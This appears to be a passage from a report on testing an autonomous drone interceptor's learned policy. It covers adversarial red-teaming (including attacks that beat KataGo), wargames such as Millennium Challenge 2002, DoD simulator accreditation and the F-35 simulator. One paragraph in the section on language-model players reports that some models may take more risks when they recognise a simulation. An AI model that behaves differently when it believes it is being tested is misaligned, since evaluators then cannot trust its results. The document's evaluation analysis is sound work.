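The buyer allows for the simulator being optimistic by three points, so the interceptor needs a simulated win rate of at least 93%. It has to win at least 475 of 500 engagements because it would do so less than 5% of the time if its true rate in the simulator were below 93%. The engagements have to be new because choosing the attack that looks most damaging exaggerates its damage, just as choosing the policy that looks best exaggerates its win rate. If human pilots found the attack, testers can script it and run the script 500 times.

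Using different methods matters as much as the size of the budget. One team might train an attacker by reinforcement learning while another searches for difficult starting situations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search method, MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which a policy fails, without training an attacker. At least one team should consist of people who have not worked on the interceptor.

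The buyer should base the testing budget on what the enemy could spend looking for a winning tactic before the next update, and err on the high side. All 50 interceptors would run the same policy, so a tactic that beats one would beat them all, and the enemy can afford to spend far more than one interceptor is worth to find it.

With its present policy, the interceptor fails immediately, because tactic B requires few resources and holds its win rate to 40%. If a retrained version passes, the test agency can report that no team found a winning attack within the stated budget. It can't use that result to estimate the probability that no such attack exists, because the teams did not choose their attacks at random from all possible attacks.

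A search for weaknesses can also fail by bad luck. In the nine-round KataGo experiment, three of the attackers did fairly badly against the versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look secure. The final attacker beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Similarly, a tester who had used only the separately trained attacker would have reported that a program lost 4% of games at 4,096 visits, although the same program lost 42% to another attacker at 65,536 visits.

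The rule also cannot cover an enemy who exceeds the stated budget, knows something the teams don't, or uses equipment that neither the simulator nor the test range includes. The agency should therefore disclose the budget with the result, at least to the officials deciding whether to field the interceptor, and repeat the tests when intelligence suggests that the enemy has exceeded that budget.

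## What a wargame result can support

The red teams described above attack one interceptor at a time. A real enemy would also decide when to raid the site and how many drones to send, and the site's commander would decide how many interceptors to hold back. Armed forces study such decisions with wargames, which are simulated conflicts in which people, or software standing in for them, choose what to do.

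### How a wargame differs from a batch of runs

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses a definition from Peter Perla, who wrote a guide to wargaming. Under this definition, a wargame involves no actual forces, and the players' decisions affect events and respond to them. Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, adds that a computer program on its own is not a wargame. The interceptor's 1,000 runs would not count, because nobody made any decisions during them.

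A wargame also needs a way to determine what happens when the players' forces meet. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, the outcome comes from fixed rules, tables or a computer model. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide it, and they may work backwards from a situation the sponsor wants the players to face. Rubel thinks freely assessed games can expose defects in a plan but can't show who would win.

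Most wargames are also played only once, which makes luck a serious problem. In a Naval War College class, a small fleet crippled a larger one because its player rolled five hits in a row on a ten-sided die, where only a one or two counted as a hit. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000 (0.2⁵). "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" the other player complained. Such a streak would barely change the average of 1,000 simulator runs, but in a wargame played once it is the only result, and every later decision follows from it.

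### When the rules assume the success

Suppose six officers defend the site with 50 interceptors, and six others attack it with 60 drones. The game's designer takes a 97% success rate for the interceptors from the simulator, so whenever an interceptor meets a drone, an umpire rolls a hundred-sided die and the interceptor wins on 97 or less. The interceptors stop about 97% of the drones they engage. The manufacturer announces that they performed superbly in a wargame, but the game has added no evidence for the 97% rate, because the designer built that rate into the rules.

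The same game can produce a real finding. Suppose the attackers send 30 decoys first. The defenders can't tell them from armed drones, so they launch 30 interceptors, which then need an hour to recharge. Ten minutes later, 30 armed drones arrive, and only the remaining 20 interceptors are ready. At least ten drones get through, even if every interceptor hits its target.

That result depends on two rules that engineers can check, that decoys look like armed drones and that recharging takes an hour. Nobody wrote the result itself into the rules, and it doesn't depend on the 97% figure. A sensitivity analysis can expose hidden assumptions in the rules. If changing 97% to 80% changes a conclusion, that conclusion is no better supported than the 97% figure.

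Officials have mistaken such assumptions for findings. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes a 2001 American game, Unified Vision, in which the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing force. The controllers told him that American forces had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the American commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which ran the game, then told Congress that the game had corroborated the command's ideas about future warfare. At most, the game could have shown what might follow if the sensors worked.

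### Insight or proof

Rubel accepts the common view that wargames produce insights, not proofs, and bases his argument on the kind of problem they address. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge because they understand the problem. They can handle random wind gusts if they know how often gusts occur. An opponent's choices are harder to handle, and the hardest problems are those in which nobody knows all the important factors. War is usually like this, so analysts can't write a complete model of it and run it a thousand times, but they can put experienced people in a simplified version and see what they notice. Rubel calls the results "indicative", meaning that they point to possibilities and to plausible links between cause and effect. Someone still has to judge whether those links would hold in a real war.

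The most valuable product of the wargame that the Japanese navy played before the Battle of Midway in 1942 was a question, which a count of ships sunk would not have captured. In the game, American bombers sank a Japanese carrier on a very lucky roll, and the umpires restored it. Historians have often cited this as arrogance, but Rubel defends the umpires because bombers of that type had rarely hit ships. He thinks the planners' real mistake was to ignore a question raised during the game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. American carriers then did so at Midway.

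Some findings are firmer than this because they concern parts of a wargame that are real. In a homeland security game, officials from one state learned that actual procedures required them to request federal help formally after a disaster. The interceptor's buyer might similarly discover that the site's commander needs permission from headquarters to launch at night, which takes four minutes to get. An attacker flying at 45 metres per second covers 10.8 kilometres in that time.

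Other researchers want to draw stronger conclusions from wargames. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) helped to develop experimental wargaming, in which researchers run a controlled game many times. Reddie (2024) presents it as a way to establish causes, generalise and replicate results better than older games could. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) explains how political scientists can build games to develop and test theories, particularly about rare events that leave little other evidence.

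Suppose researchers want to know whether commanders open fire sooner when their interceptors are autonomous. They give 40 teams of officers the same scenario, with autonomous interceptors for a random half and interceptors that a person steers for the rest. If 14 of the 20 teams with autonomous interceptors fire before identifying the target, and only 6 of the other 20 do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2.6% of the time. If each group had only six teams, and four with autonomous interceptors fired early compared with two of the others, the proportions would be similar but the evidence very weak, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

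The 40-team experiment has good internal validity, meaning researchers can be fairly confident that autonomy caused the difference within the game. External validity is whether the result also holds outside the game. Real commanders might be more careful because a mistake could kill people, or less careful because they are exhausted. A game can have either kind of validity without the other. A single realistic game with the site's actual commander may closely resemble a real raid, but if the commander fires early, nobody can tell whether autonomy was the reason.

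The two camps partly agree. Rubel accepts that researchers have repeated simple games often enough to obtain valid statistics about command and control. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues count ecological validity, the resemblance to settings in which people actually make decisions, among wargames' strengths. They disagree mainly about how much of a war researchers can remove to make a game repeatable before the results stop applying to war. The answer probably depends on the claim. The 40-team experiment could support a claim about how officers treat autonomous weapons, but it would provide no evidence about the interceptor's win rate, because the game's rules would still set that rate.

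Critics of wargames say that sponsors, players and umpires can introduce biases that repetition doesn't remove. Reddie lists all three among the method's analytical problems. Rubel notes that contractors who hope for more work have an incentive to tell sponsors what they want to hear. Players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, and they have no reason to save forces for the day after the game ends. Umpires may sink ships just to see how a headquarters handles the reports. If all 40 teams come from the same staff college and the same umpire judges every game, the same biases will affect all 40 games.

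### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a wargame concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, which combined a computer-assisted wargame with live exercises. Congress ordered it, and it cost $250 million. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and assessed a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. The scenario was set in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the American side, Blue, and Van Riper again led the opposing force, Red.

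Blue issued an ultimatum that Van Riper knew Red's government could not accept, so he attacked first. Red fired missiles from land, ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats loaded with explosives rushed the fleet. Zenko reports that 19 American ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, and quotes Van Riper saying it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

General Buck Kernan, who headed Joint Forces Command, then had the controllers refloat the ships. Live troops were waiting to practise a landing, and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a slightly different account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) says the controllers ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships, and set the losses by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue. The Pentagon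 released this report, with some passages removed, eleven years after it was requested, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

Restarting was reasonable because stopping would have wasted the live exercise, and Blue could learn more by trying again. Bell called the attack a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson", and his side fended off Red's later attacks. A restart doesn't harm the evidence as long as the report includes the first result and doesn't present the second attempt as the first.

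However, the first result was itself doubtful, because Red's success may have depended partly on flaws in the simulation. In the briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan explained that the live ships had to stay in approved training lanes close to shore. The simulation placed its ships in the same positions, although the Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. Controllers had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems, which had been attacking commercial traffic.

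Van Riper's report addresses a related flaw, which was that some of Blue's simulated missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer reassessed the losses without hits from air-launched missiles, and only one more ship survived. But the reassessment left the ships' positions and the hits from other missiles unchanged, so it answers only part of Kernan's objection. The sinking was a good reason to investigate such an attack, but 19 ships is not a reliable estimate of the damage.

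A finding about Blue's decisions may be more dependable. Van Riper writes that on 26 July Red rehearsed the strike over land with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft and saw no reaction from Blue. An intelligence summary from 15 July had already described Red training for a coordinated strike on a valuable ship. If this account is right, Blue overlooked a warning, regardless of how many simulated missiles hit their targets.

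The later limits on Red weakened the evidence much more than the restart did. From 29 July, the exercise director sent guidance to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, who soon stepped down as commander. Red had to leave air defences where Blue could destroy them and could not fire on aircraft carrying Blue's troops. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers scripted the surrender of two. Blue also failed to find Red's simulated commander, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August.

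The director also refused to let Red use chemical weapons. Van Riper says he was told that using them did not fit the character he was playing. Kernan said that a real force would have waited or landed somewhere else, but that the exercise had no time for either. Even if Kernan's reason was sound, a landing that succeeded because Red could not use its weapons is no evidence that a landing would succeed if Red could use them.

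According to the command's final report, as Zenko quotes it, Red's free play "was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and this scripting ensured a Blue victory. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. Blue's victory was not evidence that the concept would defeat an enemy who was free to respond, though Blue's players may still have learned a lot about planning and communicating, which was much of what the command wanted to study.

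Blue's missile defences also succeeded because of the game's rules. Van Riper reports that Blue fired 117 interceptor missiles in a game set in 2007, although the only suitable type would not exist until 2008, when only 50 would be available. He advised drawing "absolutely no conclusions" from the defences' success.

### Wargames in arguments for buying weapons

GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the Pentagon's wargaming, found broad agreement among officials that a single game should not justify any major decision, and that wargames do not show which weapons to buy or how many. Yet in guidance that GAO quotes, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff says that wargames and experiments provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". The Marine Corps used wargames, along with exercises and other analysis, to support a ten-year plan that eliminates or shrinks some kinds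 of unit.

The two positions are compatible if a wargame identifies a need and other evidence shows that a particular weapon meets it. The raid on the site could reveal that the defenders need a way to recognise decoys. Tests on a range would then be needed to establish whether a certain camera can recognise them. Gordon, in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, cites Becca Wasser, who ran wargames at the Center for a New American Security. She similarly warned that the department should be cautious about relying on wargames alone to argue for particular capabilities.

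Sellers have an interest in blurring this distinction. Officials at one military command told GAO that a game run by an aerospace contractor made them question whether the company was using it to promote systems it sold. GAO doesn't identify the company or the systems. Officials also advised caution about games that run on a contractor's proprietary software, because the sponsor may not be able to inspect the rules.

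Suppose a manufacturer publishes a game in which the side with uncrewed fighters beats the side without them. Before treating it as a reason to buy the aircraft, a reader should find out what the rules assumed about:

- how often each aircraft destroys its target, and how often the enemy shoots it down
- how many aircraft are ready to fly each day, and how many the same money would buy of the alternative
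- what happens when the enemy jams their data links.

If the rules gave the aircraft a 90% chance of destroying each target, that assumption may explain the victory. The game could still show how commanders use uncrewed aircraft, for example by sending them ahead to draw fire. But if commanders do this only because the rules make the aircraft cheap, that finding also depends on whether the price is realistic.

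Outsiders often can't check these assumptions. Even within the department, GAO found that wargame data was spread across separate systems, that many organisations did not contribute to the central repository, and that some officials didn't know it existed. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, is building an open archive of wargames, which should help researchers outside government.

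GAO made ten recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have each carried out one, on education and qualifications for wargaming staff. As of December 2025, the other seven were still open and GAO had received no progress updates on them. They include assessing the risks of using outside providers and setting common standards for reporting data. Better training is useful, but a buyer can't use it to establish whether a contractor's rules favour the contractor's product.

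### Language models as players

Language models can now take the place of human players, which makes games much easier to repeat. A model could play the raid on the site 1,000 times overnight, each time from the same starting position. Researchers could then change one condition, such as whether the interceptors are autonomous, and run another 1,000 games. They would have a precise estimate of how the change affected that model's decisions, without having to recruit 40 teams of officers.

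The interceptor's buyer needs to know what enemy commanders would do, and many games by one player are a poor sample of how different players would act. Suppose a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between players and the rest from chance within each game. Then *n* games by one player are equivalent to *n* / (1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1)) independent games. That is about 9.9 for 1,000 games and still just under 10 for 10,000. Ten games, each played by a different commander, would be about as informative.

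Even this is generous, because it treats the model as if it were picked at random from the population of enemy commanders. Adding more models helps less than adding more people might, since many models learn from similar text and may share the same habits. Running a model many times therefore makes up for the small number of games only when the question is about the model itself, as it would be if an armed force planned to let that model advise its commanders.

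Researchers can check how well a model substitutes for people by giving both the same game. Suppose 12 of 40 teams of officers (30%) send decoys first, while the model does so in 20 of 1,000 games (2%). The model is then a poor substitute for those officers on that decision, and running it more times won't change this. If the rates had matched, they would support using the model for similar decisions, but not for different ones, such as when to surrender. A new version of the model would need a new comparison.

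Agreement between the officers and the model can also be misleading, because both may recognize that they are in a game and take risks that they would avoid in a real war. Rubel's point about aggressive players applies to the officers, and Anthropic's replication of its cybersecurity incidents suggested that some models may also take more risks in what they identify as a simulation.

Language models seem better suited to suggesting tactics than to estimating how often enemies will use them. EURISKO's simulated battles produced a fleet that human players had not thought of, and a language model might propose hundreds of ways to raid the site. Officers could discard the impossible ones, and testers could try the rest in the simulator and then fly the most dangerous against the real interceptor. A tactic that beats the interceptor in those flights is a problem even if a language model suggested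 it.

### Claims that a wargame can and cannot support

For the interceptor, a well-run wargame could support these claims:

- Attackers can exhaust the defence with decoys, provided the rules about decoys and recharging are accurate.
- The site's launch procedure takes too long at night, if the players used the real procedure.
- Officers like those who played tend to fire sooner when the interceptors are autonomous, if many randomly assigned teams played the same game.

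It could not support these:

- The interceptor wins at least 90% of real engagements.
- The enemy will use decoys in 30% of raids, because 30% of the teams did.
- The defence is secure because the attacking players lost. They may not have found the best response to it.
- The buyer should choose this interceptor over a competitor, when the difference between them is a number in the rules.

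## How test agencies accredit a simulator

A wargame cannot establish the interceptor's win rate, so the buyer still needs the simulator. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires someone with authority to accredit any simulation that supports Department of Defense decisions. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets out who does what, and in which order, when simulator runs replace live data in operational tests.

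### From the plan to the signature

For the interceptor, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The service's operational test agency writes an accreditation plan. It sets the criteria that the simulator must meet, including how much uncertainty is acceptable.
2. The simulation manager, who is responsible for building and maintaining the simulator, writes a plan for verifying and validating it. This plan lists the measurements to compare, the conditions to vary, the live data to collect and the exact points to simulate.
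3. The interceptor's program manager schedules the flights, assigns people and money, and makes sure that contracts give the government access to the manufacturer's models. A working group of specialists identifies the live data that validation will need.
4. Testers fly the live trials. The simulation manager compares them with the simulator's results and reports on the match.
5. The test agency decides whether the simulator meets the criteria and issues an accreditation report.
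6. The agency plans the runs for record, whose results will count in the official evaluation. The simulation manager reports those results with their uncertainty.

If a program is on the oversight list of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Director also approves the overall simulation strategy and reviews the validation plan. The plan must arrive at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the runs for record. Afterwards, the Director's staff review the reports and analyse the data themselves to decide how far to rely on it. The Director can therefore give little weight to a simulator's results even if the test agency has accredited the simulator.

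Other organisations may have a say in parts of the simulator. Under the instruction, each service has final authority over models of its own forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency over models of foreign forces. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for how simulations represent terrain. A dispute over the attacking drone's speed would therefore go to a different agency from a dispute over the height of the hills around the site.

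The test agency signs the accreditation, rather than the program manager, who usually wants the program to succeed. But the program manager still appoints the head of the working group and controls much of the money and the schedule. The agency can refuse to sign, but it depends on the program manager for many of the flights it would need before it could agree to sign.

Whatever the agency decides, the instruction requires a record of the simulator's version, its intended use, the criteria, the sources of data, the known limitations and the decision. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether the accreditation applies to the software they are using.

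### Limited accreditation, refusal and waiver

The interceptor's original 970 wins would not be runs for record under this procedure, because nobody had accredited the simulator when the engineers ran it. The test agency would have to accredit it and then rerun the engagements. Rerunning them takes little time when software controls both sides, and this order lets the agency judge the simulator before it knows the official score.

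The agency may accept the simulator for only part of its intended use. Neither document defines a "limited accreditation", but the idea is simple. Suppose the live trials all took place in winds below 7 metres per second, so the agency accredits the simulator only up to that speed. It then repeats the 1,000 runs, with these results:

| Wind | Runs | Wins | Win rate | Accredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
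| Up to 7 metres per second | 700 | 690 | 98.6% | Yes |
| 7 to 10 metres per second | 300 | 280 | 93.3% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97.0% | In part |

Only the 700 runs in light winds can count toward the official win rate. Excluding the other runs raises the rate from 97% to 98.6%, but the remaining runs cover fewer conditions than the buyer asked for. A summary that gave the higher figure without mentioning the wind limit would be seriously misleading.

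A limitation can also be a known fault that the agency accepts. If the simulator handles one of the twelve attack routes badly, the agency might accredit it on condition that analysts leave that route out and testers fly it live.

If the agency refuses accreditation, the runs cannot count in the official evaluation. Engineers can still use the simulator to compare designs or find faults. The agency can wait for a better version, fly more live trials, or report that nobody has tested the drone in those conditions.

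For programs on the oversight list, the Director can also approve a waiver that lets the runs for record go ahead before accreditation. This could be sensible if forty pilots were available for one week and the validation report was a month late. But a waiver changes only the order of events, so if validation later showed that the simulated camera saw 300 metres too far, the runs would still be misleading. The manual doesn't specify what should happen to the results in that case, so the agency and the Director would do well to agree on it when they arrange the waiver.

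### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The accreditation of the Joint Simulation Environment, which the military built to finish testing the F-35 fighter, has perhaps the fullest public record of any American accreditation. People fly the F-35, so the case offers little guidance on learned policies, but it shows how accreditation can go wrong even with plenty of money and attention.

The simulator is at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. F-35 pilots sit in realistic cockpits inside domes that display the view outside, and other pilots fly the enemy aircraft from similar domes. Software simulates the ground defences, the missiles and the supporting aircraft. Each simulated F-35 runs on Lockheed Martin's digital model of the jet, known as F-35 In-A-Box.

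The F-35's initial operational test included 153 mission trials, 89 in the open air and 64 (42%) in the simulator. In 11 of the simulator trials, the F-35s defended against crewed aircraft, and in 22 they defended against cruise missiles. In the other 31, they attacked enemy aircraft, air defences and ground targets in the same mission.

Test ranges could not host these trials because they lacked the latest enemy systems and could not reproduce them in realistic numbers. In its fiscal 2020 review, DOT&E called the simulator the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately, apart from combat against a near-peer adversary.

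Lockheed Martin had been developing an earlier simulator for the purpose. In 2015 the F-35 program office transferred the work to a government team, which expected to finish in 2017. The expected date then kept moving:

| When officials gave the estimate | When they expected the simulator or its trials |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 2017 |
| Late 2020 | Mid to late 2021 |
| December 2021 | No official date |
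| Late 2022 | August 2023 |

The fiscal 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* attributes the delays mainly to the team underestimating how hard it would be to integrate and accredit such a complex simulator. The contract also caused delays. In 2020, pandemic travel restrictions kept apart the teams that needed to work out why certain models interacted badly. Three research institutions reviewed the project in 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and people.

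### How the team validated it

To validate the simulator, the team first checked the component models, then checked whether they worked correctly together, using data from F-35 test flights for comparison. The fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that by October 2022 the accreditation authority had rated 74% of the component packages as likely to pass. The team had two faults left to fix before the trials.

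Flight data could support only part of the simulator's intended use. The team could compare a simulated F-35 with a real one only in conditions that a test range could produce, but the simulator was meant to represent dense modern defences that no range could reproduce. Its results against those defences therefore rested on extrapolation, the quality of the intelligence about them, and checks of the simulator's individual parts.

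Even the live trials used simulation. Crews can't fire real missiles at each other, so range computers simulated the missiles and sent warnings to the F-35 pilots. A redacted report by DOT&E (2024) lists several ways the warning software was unrealistically good. It tracked missiles perfectly, and it could report a radar detection even when the pilot had put the radar on standby. DOT&E thought this very probably gave pilots much better warning than they would have in combat and sometimes skewed engagements in the F-35's favour. Nobody could measure the size of this effect, because safety rules prevent the necessary tests with live missiles.

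Anyone who uses live trials to check a simulator should find out which parts of those trials were themselves simulated. If the interceptor's test range and its simulator used the same faulty model of a warning radar, their results might agree closely and both be wrong.

### Accreditation with 65 open deficiencies

In late 2022 the F-35's operational test team proposed an approach to accreditation that AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, calls "non-traditional." The test team joined the people validating the simulator and took over management of the whole project. AFOTEC credits this with speeding up accreditation.

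The change also combined jobs that the later manual assigns to different people. Testers who manage a simulator know its faults better than an outsider would, and they have good reason to want accurate results. But they also face pressure to meet the schedule, and they judge work they directed.

The F-35 Executive Committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, on the test agencies' recommendation. The fiscal 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* says 65 deficiencies against the simulator's requirements were still open, some in the model of the F-35 itself and others in the models of threats and the battlespace. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds, judged the testing would be adequate and approved the trials. Crews completed the last trial on 21 September.

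The main verification and validation report is dated 7 September, six days after the accreditation. The committee may well have seen a draft or the underlying data, but signing before the final report makes the decision look hurried.

An open deficiency can be harmless. One that changes the colour of a display matters much less than one that makes enemy missiles turn too slowly. Officials have not published the list of 65 deficiencies, so outsiders can't tell how serious they were. The count alone is a poor guide to how good the simulator was.

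The redacted report does identify some limits of the trials:

- The simulated aircraft never broke down. In the open air, maintenance problems meant that 13 of 20 combined attack trials could not use the planned formations of four identical jets.
- The jets ran an older version of the F-35's software. DOT&E accepted this because later versions had added few capabilities.
- Most of the pilots had already flown in the simulator, and some worked for contractors.
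- The cruise-missile trials were too limited in scope for testers to assess the F-35's performance from start to finish in that mission.

The last of these affected 22 of the 64 trials, about a third. The team completed those trials and they counted, but their results could not fully answer the question about cruise missiles, so completing every trial can still leave a large part of the intended use untested.

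### Whether the wait was worth it

DOT&E sent its classified report on the F-35 in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March. By then the program had been building aircraft for nearly thirteen years, and it had built more than 900 by the time the trials ended.

The delay was arguably a success for the rules. In 2020 DOT&E warned that, without flight data to validate it, the simulator might give misleading results to commanders, Congress and the officials buying the jet. Several models still interacted badly, so trials that year could have produced an impressive score that nobody should have trusted. The *Director's Introduction* to a later DOT&E annual report says that the trials took place after thorough verification, validation and accreditation.

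Critics reply that the evidence arrived after most of the decisions it was supposed to inform. Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023) reports that full-rate approval would probably change actual production very little, because the factory was already at maximum output. If the trials revealed a serious weakness, the services might have to modify hundreds of finished jets.

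The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, adds in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that Congress had little opportunity to object. The armed services committees saw the classified report only briefly, and in October 2024 some members' staff had still not seen any version. POGO wants the law to require unclassified main conclusions and a waiting period between the test report and the production decision.

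The critics are largely right about the purchase, because a legal limit on "full-rate" production achieves little if "low-rate" production can reach 900 aircraft. The trials could still influence tactics, upgrades and later orders, but they could no longer stop the program from building a large fleet before testing the jet against the most demanding threats.

Holding the trials earlier in a worse simulator would have produced only weak evidence. The program could instead have started serious work on the simulator earlier or bought fewer jets while it waited. The interceptor's buyer has the same choice on a smaller scale, and could order ten drones now and the other forty only if the simulator is accredited and the result is good.

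### How an accreditation goes out of date

The manual requires testers to review any previously validated simulator before a new use, to see whether the old evidence still applies. It often won't, because the weapon, the enemy or the purpose has changed. Neither the instruction nor the manual sets an expiry date for accreditation.

When the F-35's simulator was accredited, its simulated jets ran software from the series that crews had used when formal testing began in December 2018, but the services had been fielding a version five series newer since May 2022. The committee's decision did not cover the newer software, so DOT&E had to assess those upgrades without the simulator.

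The next version of the simulator represents a software release called 30R08. According to the fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the program planned to accredit this version during fiscal 2026. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 article, *F-35 Lightning II*, put the date in early fiscal 2027 (which began in October 2026), about three years after the first accreditation. A second site in Nevada is due to be added, with accreditation at both sites by the summer of 2027.

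The jet's software kept changing while the simulator team worked. The program had planned three iterations of 30R08 but had needed at least thirteen by September 2025. Some updates broke functions that had worked before. A model of the jet that matched one iteration could therefore misrepresent the next.

Newer jets have different computers and software, and they will need another model. The manufacturer had delivered 158 of these jets by September 2025, before any had been through dedicated operational testing. DOT&E wants a new model for every major release, but found that the program had funded only a few.

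For the interceptor, different changes would undermine different parts of the accreditation:

| Change | Evidence that goes out of date | What testers would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| New policy on the same drone | Checks that its wins do not depend on simulator errors | A new inspection of the wins and some live flights |
| New camera | Validation of the camera model | New detection flights and a revised accreditation |
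| Faster enemy drone | The model of the attacker and the range of speeds | New intelligence, faster targets and a new intended use |
| Move to a foggy coast | Validation of visibility and wind | Flights in coastal weather |

The first row is the most awkward for a learned system. The manufacturer may need to change the policy within days to keep up with the enemy, but full accreditation can take months or years. Testers could decide in advance which changes need only a short list of checks and which need a new accreditation. They would need to be strict, because even an update that looks minor can expose new simulator errors.

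### The gap for learned policies

The Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101 in December 2024 for tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers. It does not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, which includes language models. The department said it would update the manual as test procedures for those methods matured.

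The manual therefore doesn't cover the interceptor's policy, but it may cover other parts of the drone. If engineers trained the drone's image recogniser on labelled photographs of drones and birds, for example, the manual would apply to that recogniser. Testers would need an independent set of images that shares none with the training data, includes unfamiliar examples and stays hidden from the developers.

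The omission of reinforcement learning is understandable. A fixed set of photographs can test an image recogniser because its answer to one photograph doesn't change the next. A policy trained by reinforcement learning sees different images if it turns left than if it turns right, so testers need a simulator or a real flight to find out what happens next. The closest equivalent to hidden photographs would be hidden attack routes, weather and opponents, preferably in a simulator the developers have never used.

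The manual on simulation has no exception for particular kinds of AI, so developers need an accredited simulator even for a system that learned by reinforcement. The manual bars testers from validating a simulator with the data used to build it, but it doesn't bar an agency from accrediting the same simulator in which the policy trained, where false wins are most likely.

An agency can close much of this gap itself, since it writes the accreditation criteria. It could require a second simulator, an inspection of the wins and live trials of any suspicious manoeuvre. The department's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems advises testing against simulated adversaries, which may help an agency choose such criteria. But the guidebook is for developmental testing, which developers and program offices use to improve a system, and its advice is not binding. The department could add binding rules in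 its planned revision of its testing policies.

### The 2025 cuts to the Director's office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. It previously had 94 government staff, supported by contractors. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small office might not be able to oversee critical programs adequately.

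The cuts did not change the Director's legal duties or the tasks in the simulation manual. The Director's staff still have to review validation plans, discuss drafts with the people writing them and analyse simulator results independently. With about half as many people, they will probably have to do some of this less thoroughly or for fewer programs.

There is still little evidence of how Hegseth's order has affected oversight. The Director's office continued to oversee the F-35, approving changes to its test plans in July, August and October 2025. The F-35 test team completed only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal 2025, mainly because it had lost staff, but that team is separate from the Director's office and its losses can't be blamed on the order. The F-35 is also the program least likely to be neglected. Reduced oversight would probably show up first in smaller programs,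 such as a cheap interceptor, and outsiders will find it harder to notice without the office's public reports.

### Simulators for automated vehicles

Civil regulators face a similar problem with automated vehicles, whose makers can simulate far more traffic than they can drive through. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation as part of their safety evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. UN guidelines on assessing automated driving take much the same approach.

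The EU regulation covers five properties of simulation tools: what they can represent, how accurate they are, whether the software is correct, whether people can use them properly, and whether they suit the purpose. The manufacturer must document how it verified and validated the tools and estimated their uncertainty. It must also show that it controls versions and data, and that its staff have the necessary expertise. An approval authority then assesses this evidence.

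Much of this resembles military accreditation, but the roles differ. The carmaker chooses the tools, runs them and argues that they are credible, and the authority reviews that argument from outside. Under the American manual, the test agency sets the criteria and plans the runs that count toward the evaluation. The military arrangement gives the examiner more control over the evidence, though the F-35 case shows that this control can draw the examiner into building the simulator.

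Carmakers also have much better data for validating their simulators. They can compare simulated braking with thousands of real stops, and record how ordinary drivers merge, hesitate and make mistakes. Other drivers may adapt to an automated car, and a few may take advantage of it, but they rarely study it to find ways to destroy it. A close match with last year's traffic is therefore stronger evidence that a driving simulator will predict next year's traffic than a close match with last year's attacks would be that the interceptor's simulator will predict next year's attacks.

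The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report on how their vehicles perform after approval. An equivalent rule for the interceptor would require the buyer to compare every real engagement with the simulator's prediction. The test agency would then learn early if the simulator it had accredited no longer represented the enemy accurately.

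## Combining simulated and live results in the fielding decision

Even with an accredited simulator, the buyer must reconcile two win rates, one from thousands of simulated engagements and one from a few dozen live trials. Pooling the results would be a mistake, because the simulated engagements would almost entirely determine the combined rate.

### What live trials can show alone

The simplest demonstration uses no simulator. Testers fly a fixed number of trials and pass the interceptor only if it wins them all. An interceptor with a real win rate of 90% would win 29 independent trials in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so 29 wins in 29 trials show a win rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing a win rate of at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a loss.

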